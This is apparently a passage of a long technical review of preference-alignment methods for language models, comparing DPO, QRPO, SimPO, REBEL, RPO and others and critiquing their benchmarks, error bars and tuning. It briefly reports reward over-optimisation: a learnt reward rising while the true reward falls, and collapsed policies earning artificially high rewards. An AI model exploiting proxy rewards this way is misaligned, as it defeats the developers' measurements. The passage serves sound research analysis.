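A large test isn't always enough to expose a slow program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission to the USA Computing Olympiad that scored full marks on the official tests despite such a flaw. The problem involved up to 200,000 cows, each with a strategy for a game. The program grouped cows with the same strategy, then ran a loop for each group whose length was the square of the group's size. An automated system found the flaw and gave every cow the same strategy, which made the loop run 40 billion times and exceed the time limit.

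Because the test doesn't check how long code takes to run, it favours any alignment algorithm that leads the model to write simple but slow solutions. The test counts these as correct, though LeetCode itself would reject many of them.

The problems are also narrow, since each has a complete statement and asks for one standalone function. Jain and colleagues tested models on three tasks besides writing code: repairing a faulty program, predicting what a program returns, and predicting the right output for a test. Scores on the four tasks were correlated, but the gaps between models varied by task. Claude 3 Opus, for example, overtook GPT-4 at predicting test outputs. Real projects add further difficulties. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with model-written ones, inspected 212 of them by hand, and found that a high pass rate on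 a project's tests did not guarantee correct code.

### DPO and BoNBoN on other coding tests

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared DPO and BoNBoN on several coding benchmarks, though not on LeetCode. BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best answer with a loss that contrasts it with the worst. They trained five models with each method, starting from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote its own training answers, and each preference pair consisted of one program that passed its tests and one that failed.

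The table gives pass@1 for the instruction-tuned versions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are older benchmarks with many extra tests.

| Model | HumanEval+: before (%) | DPO (%) | BoNBoN (%) | MBPP+: before (%) | DPO (%) | BoNBoN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 62.8 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
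| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 44.4 |

DPO beats BoNBoN in eight of the ten comparisons, ties once and loses once. The largest gap is 3.0 points on a benchmark of 164 problems, where the standard error is nearly 4, so no single comparison is conclusive. When training starts from the pretrained models, however, BoNBoN is ahead in five comparisons and DPO in three, with two ties. Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that no method is best for every model and objective.

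The instruction-tuned model often scored as well without further alignment as it did with either method. DPO improved three of the ten scores, left three unchanged and lowered four. The paper's summary is more favourable and reports that alignment improved instruction-tuned models in 51% of functional tests. But another passage gives net improvements in only 15.8% of cases and declines in 47.4%, so the individual scores are a better guide.

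The starting model made a larger difference than the choice of alignment method. DPO raised the pretrained Llama 3's score on HumanEval+ from 32.3% to 47.6%, and BoNBoN reached the same score. The instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 54.9%, without further training.

Sivapiran and Uddin also tested whether alignment made code more readable and better explained, which running the code can't measure. They trained separate models on preferences about these qualities and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the results out of 10. DPO raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 5.4 to 6.5, while the other four instruction-tuned models stayed about the same or declined. In a check on 200 problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings were within three points of a human annotator's 85% of the time. That is a wide tolerance on a ten-point scale, since most of the differences between methods were about a tenth of a point.

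## QRPO, a study that used all three signals, 2025

Most of the comparisons described so far tested only chat or only coding, and each team tuned its models differently. Matrenok and colleagues trained models with QRPO, DPO, SimPO and REBEL under a single protocol and scored them with a reward model, AlpacaEval 2 and LeetCode problems. They conclude that QRPO consistently achieves top performance. Their appendix gives the reward for every kind of training data they tried, which helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data.

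### Training on one answer at a time

DPO learns from pairs because the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels only in the difference between two rewards. For a single answer, the term remains:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

If developers knew $Z(x)$, they could train the policy by ordinary regression, moving its log-ratio on each scored answer towards the right-hand side of the equation. QRPO makes this possible by changing the reward so that $Z(x)$ has a simple formula.

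Matrenok and colleagues start by rewriting $Z(x)$ as an average over the reference model's own answers:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the distribution of the reference model's rewards. Estimating it from sampled answers is still infeasible when $\beta$ is small, because rare answers with very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the team calculates that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

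They therefore replace the reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\big]$$

The quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards look like, provided ties are rare. The average is then an easy integral:

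$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

For small $\beta$ the $-1$ is negligible, so $\beta\log Z_q$ is almost exactly $1+\beta\log\beta$. The loss is the squared error of the regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y)-1-\beta\log\beta-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Training should make an answer more probable only if the fraction of the reference model's answers that it beats is above $1+\beta\log\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ this threshold is 0.77. An answer that beats 90% of the reference model's answers should then become 3.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and a median answer should fall to about a fifteenth of its original probability. With $\beta=0.01$ the threshold is 0.95, and the answer that beats 90% should fall to less than a two-hundredth of its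 original probability.

At low $\beta$, even most good answers should therefore become less probable. This may explain why the preferred answer's probability falls under DPO and related methods. Matrenok and colleagues interpret QRPO's ideal policy as roughly equivalent to choosing the best of $1/\beta+1$ samples from the reference model. Their best Llama model on one dataset used $\beta=0.0003$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 3,300 samples.

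To estimate each quantile, the experimenter samples answers from the reference model and scores them before training. The team used 20 answers per prompt for LeetCode, three for UltraFeedback and one for the other chat dataset, Magpie-Air. With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high and 0 otherwise.

More reference answers helped when the training answers came from the reference model itself, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, because most of the stronger model's answers beat nearly everything the reference model writes. Matrenok and colleagues say in their project summary that one to three reference answers are enough for high-quality offline data.

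### How the team trained 225 models per algorithm

The team started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on the open Tülu 3 instruction data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. It chose these models because they had received instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Magpie-Air supplied 98,000 training prompts with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either starting model. UltraFeedback supplied about 61,000 prompts with answers from many models, which the team considers much lower in quality.

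The experimenters used six data settings for each of the four combinations of model and dataset. They trained the model with or without first fine-tuning it on the preferred answers, and they used either the dataset's stored answers, the best and worst of six answers sampled from the model before training, or a random pair from those six. In each setting, they ran every algorithm with three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, which makes 54 runs per algorithm for each combination of model and dataset. Nine more runs on LeetCode bring the total to 225 per algorithm.

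The QRPO study improves in several ways on the recipe that Meng and colleagues popularised. All four algorithms had the same number of runs. ArmoRM both ranked the answers for DPO and SimPO and scored them for REBEL and QRPO, except that the stored UltraFeedback pairs kept their GPT-4 labels. The team also published its decoding settings and, unlike many of the teams it criticises, explained how it chose the final models.

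To choose a model, the team saved five checkpoints of each run and scored their answers to a validation half of the held-out prompts. They took the best checkpoint for each data setting and kept those whose ArmoRM reward was statistically close to the highest. They then narrowed the list by a length-controlled version of the reward and, if several remained, chose the one with the highest raw reward. They ran AlpacaEval 2 only on the chosen model, so the reported win rates are not inflated by selecting a model on its benchmark score.

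The algorithms had equal numbers of runs but were not tuned equally thoroughly. SimPO has a margin $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$, and the team fixed $\gamma$ at 0.5 to keep SimPO within nine combinations. SimPO's developers had searched six margins. The team took DPO's range for $\beta$ from earlier papers but chose QRPO's after preliminary experiments on another chat dataset.

Several of the best settings were also at the edge of the range searched. DPO's chosen models used $\beta=0.01$, the smallest value tried, on Llama with both chat datasets and on LeetCode. QRPO's chosen $\beta$ was at one end of its range in three of the four chat experiments. A wider search might have raised either method's scores.

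### Measuring reward at equal length

ArmoRM's developers had tried to remove its bias towards length, but Matrenok and colleagues found that some bias remained on answers unlike those in UltraFeedback. They therefore also reported a length-controlled reward, calculated in three steps.

The first step puts rewards and lengths on a common scale. For each prompt, the team computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reference model's rewards and lengths. They then express the trained model's answer in those units:

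$$R_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},\qquad L_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

This adjusts for the fact that some prompts are harder than others and some need longer answers. Next, they fit a straight line to all the answers of one trained model:

$$R_{\mathrm{norm}}=k\,L_{\mathrm{norm}}+b+\varepsilon$$

The slope $k$ shows how the reward changes with length for that model. Finally, they subtract the part of the reward that the line associates with length and convert back to the original scale:

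$$R_{\mathrm{LC}}=R-k\,\sigma_R\,\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.190 and is 1.5 standard deviations longer than usual, with $\sigma_R=0.02$. If $k=0.4$, the correction subtracts 0.012 and the length-controlled reward is 0.178. If $k=-0.4$, meaning the model's longer answers tend to score worse, the correction adds 0.012 and the result is 0.202, so a model that writes long answers can gain from the correction.

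Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one has no $\tanh$ to limit the effect of extreme lengths. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the reference model's, the corrected score is a guess about answers of a length the model rarely writes.

Correcting for length sharply changed the ranking of one of QRPO's Llama runs. The team first fine-tuned the model on Magpie-Air's preferred answers, then trained it on random pairs of its own samples. This run's raw reward of 0.179 was the second-lowest of QRPO's six data settings, but its length-controlled reward of 0.199 was the second-highest. The 0.020 difference is almost half of what QRPO's best run gained over the starting model.

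### Results on the chat tasks

The first table gives the mean ArmoRM reward on the test prompts, with the raw reward before the slash and the length-controlled reward after it.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1519 / 0.1518 | 0.1293 / 0.1294 | 0.1598 / 0.1598 | 0.1349 / 0.1348 |
| DPO | 0.1943 / 0.1904 | 0.1491 / 0.1493 | 0.1901 / 0.1898 | 0.1480 / 0.1465 |
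| SimPO | 0.1976 / 0.1975 | 0.1539 / 0.1535 | 0.1884 / 0.1879 | 0.1472 / 0.1478 |
| REBEL | 0.1937 / 0.1889 | 0.1487 / 0.1488 | 0.1864 / 0.1884 | 0.1457 / 0.1466 |
| QRPO | 0.1972 / 0.2005 | 0.1504 / 0.1556 | 0.1886 / 0.1893 | 0.1469 / 0.1470 |

QRPO never has the highest raw reward. It is level with SimPO on Llama with Magpie-Air, where the 0.0004 gap is about as large as the reported noise. SimPO is clearly ahead on Llama with UltraFeedback, and DPO has the highest raw reward in both Mistral experiments. QRPO has the highest length-corrected reward on Llama with both datasets.

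The second table gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rates in the same format.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air (%) | Llama, UltraFeedback (%) | Mistral, Magpie-Air (%) | Mistral, UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 / 18.1 | 10.8 / 18.1 | 21.6 / 27.6 | 21.4 / 27.2 |
| DPO | 53.7 / 47.7 | 34.3 / 39.4 | 49.8 / 42.1 | 39.0 / 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.6 / 49.2 | 39.2 / 47.0 | 49.9 / 44.0 | 34.8 / 38.8 |
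| REBEL | 45.5 / 46.3 | 37.8 / 39.5 | 46.5 / 40.7 | 35.5 / 31.5 |
| QRPO | 56.5 / 50.6 | 65.6 / 49.8 | 46.6 / 44.4 | 36.7 / 38.8 |

QRPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in three of the four experiments, leading SimPO, the runner-up each time, by 1.4, 2.8 and 0.4 points. In the fourth, QRPO, DPO and SimPO tie at 38.8%. QRPO also has the highest raw win rate on Llama, by a very large margin with UltraFeedback, but it trails DPO and SimPO by about three points on Mistral with Magpie-Air.

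### Why an error of 0.1 points is too small

Most of the published standard errors for the length-controlled win rates are implausibly small, which makes even QRPO's smallest leads look secure. They are only 0.1 points, compared with about 1.8 for the raw win rates, although both come from the same 805 judgements. Removing the effect of length can make an estimate somewhat more precise, but not by a factor of eighteen.

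The two errors probably differ because they measure different things. A standard error of 0.1 over 805 instructions implies that the individual values have a standard deviation of only $0.1\times\sqrt{805}$, or about 3 percentage points. The judge's verdicts vary far more, since many are close to 0% or 100%. But the length-controlled win rate averages the regression's fitted probabilities, which differ between instructions only through the instruction term. If a model's results depend little on an instruction's difficulty, these probabilities are nearly the same for every instruction, so their standard error is tiny.

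An error calculated this way omits the uncertainty in the regression. A different set of 805 instructions would give different verdicts and a different estimate of the model's strength. An experimenter could measure this uncertainty by resampling the instructions many times and refitting the regression each time.

The results allow a rough check of the published error because they list Mistral's starting model twice, once for each dataset, with length-controlled win rates of 27.6% and 27.2%. The model and benchmark are the same, so the 0.4-point difference presumably comes from generating and judging the answers again. That difference is four times the published error for the trained models and as large as QRPO's lead over SimPO on Mistral with Magpie-Air.

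If the length-controlled win rate is about as noisy as the raw one, and two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a lead has to exceed about 3.5 points to be significant. QRPO's lead over REBEL exceeds that in all four experiments. Its lead over DPO does so only on Llama with UltraFeedback, where QRPO beats both DPO and REBEL by about ten points. None of its leads over SimPO is large enough, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

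The error bars on the rewards come from three seeds, but these only repeat the sampling of answers from a finished model. Differences between training runs would add further uncertainty, but Matrenok and colleagues explain that repeating the training was too expensive.

### The same algorithms on the same data

The main results compare each algorithm at its best data setting. This suits a developer who is free to choose the data, but it means that a difference between two algorithms can come partly from the data. All four algorithms did best in the same setting only on Llama with Magpie-Air, where that setting was training on the stored answers after fine-tuning on the preferred ones.

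The appendix results allow 24 comparisons with the data setting held fixed, one for each combination of model, dataset and data setting. Each comparison uses every algorithm's best checkpoint from nine runs. SimPO has the highest raw reward in 13 of them, DPO in nine, and REBEL and QRPO in one each. On the length-controlled reward, SimPO leads in eight, QRPO in seven, DPO in five and REBEL in four. Many of these leads are tiny, and runs on related data aren't independent. Still, QRPO's high rank in the main results clearly depends on the length correction and on the freedom to choose the data setting.

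The data setting often changed the score more than the algorithm did. On Llama with Magpie-Air, DPO's raw reward ranged from 0.176 to 0.194 across the six settings. In the setting where all four algorithms did best, their rewards ranged only from 0.194 to 0.198.

QRPO also failed to improve the model in some settings. When the team trained Mistral on random pairs of its own samples for UltraFeedback prompts, the best QRPO checkpoint was step zero, before QRPO training began, both with and without the preliminary fine-tuning. SimPO failed in the same way once, on Llama with Magpie-Air's stored answers and no preliminary fine-tuning. A table of best results leaves out how often a method fails, which a developer who can't try six kinds of data would want to know.

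Matrenok and colleagues say that most of their best chat models, whatever the algorithm, came from weak regularisation and stored answers. They expect that combination to be unstable in large training pipelines that cover many tasks. They say it gives research papers their best results because high variance and a search over settings produce high scores on a narrow task. When they compared values of $\beta$ for QRPO, training on the model's own samples worked better at $\beta=0.1$, the strength that Meta used for Llama 3.

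### Less length bias, but longer answers

QRPO's raw win rate on Llama with UltraFeedback is 65.6%, 26 points above SimPO's. The length correction lowers QRPO's rate by nearly 16 points, to 49.8%. A drop that large usually means that a model wins mainly because its answers are longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Yet Matrenok and colleagues conclude that QRPO has less length bias than DPO and SimPO.

Their evidence comes from a different measurement. They sampled answers to test prompts from each trained policy and compared each answer's built-in reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with its length, measured in standard deviations of the reference model's answer lengths for that prompt. Longer answers had higher built-in rewards for DPO and SimPO, but this trend was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL.

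This slope is separate from the average length of a policy's answers. A policy that adds 300 words to every answer can have a slope of zero, because its longer answers needn't have higher built-in rewards than its shorter ones. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its slope was similar. A reader or judge sees only the finished answers, so average length affects the raw win rate directly.

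The slope is also an imperfect sign of a preference for length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and when the trained policy generates the text, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers have more tokens, so we would expect some upward trend even in a policy with no preference for length. DPO's upward slope therefore doesn't prove a bias, and the flat trends for QRPO and REBEL are more surprising.

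AlpacaEval 2 gives mixed support to the claim. On Llama with Magpie-Air, the length correction lowered QRPO's win rate by 5.9 points and DPO's by 6.0, so QRPO appears to have gained as much from length as DPO. SimPO lost only 0.4 points and REBEL gained 0.8. On Mistral with Magpie-Air, QRPO looked less dependent on length, losing 2.2 points while the other three lost between 5.8 and 7.7.

Matrenok and colleagues suspect that QRPO and REBEL are less biased because they train on ArmoRM's numerical scores, which resist length bias, while DPO and SimPO use only the ranking of the two answers. This explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO, because on Magpie-Air QRPO used a single reference answer and so also trained only on whether one answer had scored at least as high as another. If QRPO really is less biased there, the reason may be the comparison with the model's own answer, the shape of the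 loss, or the very low $\beta$.

The model with the 65.6% win rate has a higher length-controlled reward (0.1556) than raw reward (0.1504). Under the formula, this happens if a model's answers are longer than the reference model's and the longest tend to score worse, or if they are shorter and the shortest tend to score worse. The large drop in win rate after length correction makes the first explanation much more likely. If so, ArmoRM gave lower scores for extra length that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favoured, which is why correcting for length raised the reward and lowered the win rate.

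The training data may also have contributed to QRPO's high score. The chosen QRPO model was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred answers and then trained on the stored ones, while the DPO, SimPO and REBEL models were trained on Llama's own samples. UltraFeedback includes answers written by GPT-4, which might have moved the model towards the judge's style. But fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone can't explain the high score, because it lowered the raw win rate from 10.8% to 7.5%. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the data would require running AlpacaEval 2 on the DPO and SimPO models trained on the same stored answers.

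Another QRPO model in this experiment also did well. Like the selected DPO and SimPO models, it was trained on the best and worst of Llama's own samples. It had a slightly higher raw reward than the QRPO model the team selected, but a lower length-controlled reward on the validation prompts. The choice between the two, and therefore the 65.6% result, depended on the length correction.

### A 2.5-point lead on LeetCode

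The coding experiment used only the Llama model. The team fine-tuned it on correct solutions from LeetCodeDataset, sampled 20 programs for each training problem, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They split each problem's programs into ten random pairs for training. As in the chat experiments, they chose the settings on one half of the held-out problems and reported scores on the other half.

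| Method | Pass rate, validation half (%) | Pass rate, test half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6 ± 1.9 | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 21.5 ± 0.6 | 18.8 ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 28.0 ± 3.7 | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 30.1 ± 1.7 | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 31.7 ± 0.6 | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 31.6 ± 2.0 | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on the test half. Judging by the errors in the table, this might be a real difference, but those errors only measure how much the score varies when the same model answers the same problems again. They don't include the variation that comes from which problems happened to be placed in the test half.

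That luck matters a great deal because the test set is so small. LeetCodeDataset has 228 test problems. The team removed fewer than 3% of all problems for having too few tests or too much text, so the test half contains roughly 111 to 114. At a pass rate of 30%, the binomial standard error is about 4.3 points. The actual standard error is somewhat lower because scores with partial credit vary less than all-or-nothing ones. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, it would be 3.8 points.

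In a paired comparison where each model's score has a standard error of 4.3 points, a lead must exceed 8.5 points to be significant if the correlation between the models is 0.5, or 5.3 points if it is 0.8. The 2.5-point lead, which amounts to fewer than three problems, would be significant only if the correlation were about 0.96. Two models trained from the same checkpoint may well succeed and fail on similar problems, but probably not to that extent.

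The validation half, which has about as many problems and the same mix of difficulties, supports the same conclusion, with DPO ahead by 0.1 points. The validation scores are a little too high because the team used them to choose the models, but this affects all four algorithms. QRPO's 10.4-point lead over SimPO is significant if the correlation is 0.5, while its 6.6-point lead over REBEL would need a higher correlation to be significant. QRPO and DPO both clearly improved on the starting model.

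SimPO's low score has several possible causes. Matrenok and colleagues point to SimPO's division by length, which its developers designed for conversation. The fixed margin may also have lowered the score, and chance must have had some effect, because the score fell by 5.7 points between the two halves.

The team argues that QRPO suits coding because it uses a program's actual score, which preferences discard. But the quantile also discards that score, since it depends only on how the program ranks among the reference model's 20 attempts. If none of those attempts passes more than 10% of the tests, a program that passes 10% receives the highest possible quantile.

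Ties cause a worse problem. If all 20 attempts at a hard problem fail every test, each attempt scores at least as high as all the others, so each has a quantile of 1. With the chosen $\beta$ of 0.01, the loss pushes the policy to make each failed program 100 times as probable. The theory avoids this by assuming that scores are continuous. Matrenok and colleagues derive another version for rewards with only a few possible values but leave it for future work. The effect on the LeetCode result depends on how many training problems had such ties.

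### One reward model in several roles

In the chat experiments, ArmoRM's scores were used to rank Magpie-Air's stored answers and the models' own samples, provide the rewards for REBEL and QRPO, select checkpoints and produce the reported rewards. Using ArmoRM for every algorithm was fair in that none had a better source of labels than the others, but the reported rewards aren't an independent check.

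Splitting the test prompts doesn't solve this. It protects against choosing a checkpoint that happened to do well on particular prompts, but ArmoRM makes the same kinds of mistakes on both halves.

AlpacaEval 2 is the only independent measure in the chat experiments, and its results only partly match ArmoRM's. On Mistral with Magpie-Air, DPO scores higher than the other three on both versions of the ArmoRM reward, but its length-controlled win rate is 2.3 points below QRPO's and 1.9 below SimPO's. These gaps could be due to chance. On Llama with UltraFeedback, the disagreement over QRPO's raw scores is far too large to be due to chance, although the prompts also differed.

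On LeetCode, the test-case pass rate was the training reward, the selection rule and the reported result, the same three roles ArmoRM had. This is less worrying than with ArmoRM, because the model's programs have to return the right outputs on problems that weren't used in training. However, the results include only the pass rate, not pass@1.

Matrenok and colleagues tested their chat models only with ArmoRM and AlpacaEval 2, so they would have missed any loss of skill in mathematics or factual knowledge. They criticise other papers for the same gap.

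Matrenok and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS in 2025 with the same claims in its abstract. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, have since used QRPO in training. This shows that the method works at a much larger scale, but not that it works better than DPO there. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO only with methods that learn from stored answers and left the comparison with online methods such as GRPO as an open question.

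## Do the rankings hold in controlled comparisons? 2024 to 2026

Researchers who propose an algorithm usually also tune the algorithms they compare it with, as Matrenok and colleagues did for QRPO. Several studies come closer to a neutral comparison. The first, by Ivison and colleagues, found that PPO did slightly better than DPO but that the choice of dataset mattered much more. Later studies mostly agree that the loss matters less than what the model learns from, but they disagree about whether PPO or DPO is better.

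### A reward model in place of the truth

A benchmark may reward different qualities from the ones that annotators preferred in the training data, so an algorithm can learn the annotators' preferences well and still score badly. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, removed this mismatch by using one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth both for labelling the training data and for scoring the results. The experiment therefore measures how well each algorithm optimises a known target, but not whether people would like the answers.

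They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 answers from an NVIDIA chat model. For another 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model. In each pair, the highest-scoring answer was the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer was the rejected one. They chose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 validation prompts and reported results on another 1,024. The win rate is how often the ground-truth model rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

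To compare losses, they wrote them in a common form:

$$\mathbb{D}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the gap between the policy's built-in rewards for two answers, and the right side is the gap between their true rewards $r^*$, scaled by $\eta$. The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far apart the two gaps are. The loss is IPO's if $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance and the right side is always one half. It is DPO's if $\mathbb{D}$ is the KL divergence between the preference probabilities that the gaps imply and the right side is infinite.

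The team's own loss, RPO-bwd, combines the real reward gap with the KL divergence. RPO-sqloo uses the squared distance instead, and for two stored answers it is essentially REBEL's loss. When the policy samples its answers during training, RPO-sqloo is equivalent to RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Method | Answers | Reward or labels from | 8B win rate (%) | 70B win rate (%) |
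|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | stored pairs | ground truth | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | stored pairs | ground truth | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RPO-bwd | stored pairs | ground truth | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| KTO | stored pairs | ground truth | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO-sqloo | stored pairs | ground truth | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO-bwd | sampled in training | ground truth | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RLOO | sampled in training | ground truth | 77.9 | 78.5 |
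| RPO-bwd | sampled in training | learnt reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RLOO | sampled in training | learnt reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

SimPO's win rate was 1.1 points higher than DPO's at 8 billion parameters and 2.1 points lower at 70 billion. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 70% is about 1.4 points, so neither gap is convincing. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, again with the ground-truth model as the judge, DPO led by 5.2 points at 70 billion parameters, but each method had only one training run at that size.

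This result is very different from the nine AlpacaEval 2 comparisons in which SimPO always beat DPO. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues didn't correct for length. The AlpacaEval 2 comparisons used the length-controlled win rate, and at least part of SimPO's lead came from that correction.

Sampling new answers during training helped much more than changing the loss on stored ones, as long as the true reward was available. The 70-billion-parameter online runs used only 13% of the prompts, and RPO-bwd still beat every offline method. RLOO, however, finished 3.2 points behind offline DPO at that size, and several of its runs crashed.

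Developers seldom have the ground truth available during training, so they must fit a reward model to labelled pairs before they can train online. When Sun and colleagues replaced the ground truth with a learnt reward model, the 8-billion-parameter RPO-bwd model's win rate fell from 78.6% to 57.3%, and the larger model's fell from 85.7% to 52.9%. The learnt reward kept rising while the true reward dropped. DPO used the same pairs without a reward model and reached 70.5% and 81.7% respectively.

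Even the low figures overstate how well the learnt reward model would do in practice, because the team chose checkpoints by their true reward on the validation prompts. A developer without the ground truth would have had to guess when to stop training. However, the team did not look for a better way to train the reward model, and a stronger one might have closed much of the gap.

Running several rounds of training also made more difference than the choice of loss function. The team ran DPO on the smaller model in three rounds, with new answers from the latest model and new labels each time. The win rate rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%, well above the best single online run. After three rounds with the larger model, online and offline RPO-bwd were almost level, at 90.1% and 90.3%.

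A separate test used synthetic prompts in place of the real ones. The DPO model trained on real prompts had the higher win rate on the usual test set (70.5% to 67.3%), but the one trained on synthetic prompts had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval's instructions (73.3% to 71.6%). The second gap is within the error, though the mean rewards showed the same reversal more clearly. So even with a perfect judge, the winner can depend on the test prompts.

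The study isn't entirely neutral, since the team recommends its own loss. Its appendix gives search ranges for RPO-bwd and RPO-sqloo but none for DPO or SimPO, so it is hard to confirm that the methods were tuned equally.

### Eighteen algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested many more algorithms on a model with only 2 billion parameters. The team, most of whom work at Google Research, made more than 3,500 training runs. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the other was to give helpful and harmless replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. A separate fine-tuned Gemma model was the starting point for each task, and another 2-billion-parameter Gemma supplied the reward. (They also tried a simple rule-based reward for summaries.)

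The team tested 27 combinations of settings for each algorithm, using three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of one setting specific to that algorithm. They used reward and ROUGE to pick the best runs, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge compare each chosen model with the model it was trained from on 200 prompts. The table gives ten of the 18 results.

| Algorithm | Summaries: win rate (%) | Dialogues: win rate (%) |
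|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

PPO and GRPO build on REINFORCE, a basic method from 1992 that samples an answer and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward. Best-of-n cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples, and a deep Q-network learns to predict the future reward of each possible next token.

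With 200 prompts the standard error is about 3.3 points, so GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries could be due to chance, while DPO's leads of 11 and 10 points over PPO probably aren't. The two tasks' rankings of all 18 algorithms broadly agree, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.7, but individual algorithms can rank very differently. IPO shares second place on summaries but is thirteenth on dialogues, where it barely beats the model it started from. The abstract lists IPO and best-of-n cloning among the consistently top-performing methods, but only GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline are near the top on both tasks.

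Another difficulty is that the judge is only 70% accurate, according to Spangher and colleagues. If its mistakes were random, a model whose answers were always better would win only 70% of comparisons. DPO's 69% win rate would then mean that its answers were almost always better, and GRPO's 75% would be higher than this maximum. Either the judge is more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to test it, or its mistakes favour the trained models. The second is quite possible, because a smaller Gemma model supplied the reward in training.

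Some policies also collapsed. In one published example, a model asked to summarise a post about a relationship repeated the fragment "increa" until it ran out of space. The team warns that collapsed models sometimes earned artificially high rewards, and advises readers to look at the reward and win rate together.

Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee equally good tuning, either. For PPO, the third setting was the temperature at which the policy samples its answers. The search left out settings that might matter more, such as PPO's limit on the size of each update. DPO's range included $\beta=0$, and the team selected this value for summaries. The standard DPO loss is constant at $\beta=0$, so the model would learn nothing from it, and $\beta$ must mean something else in this implementation.

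### What a win rate leaves out

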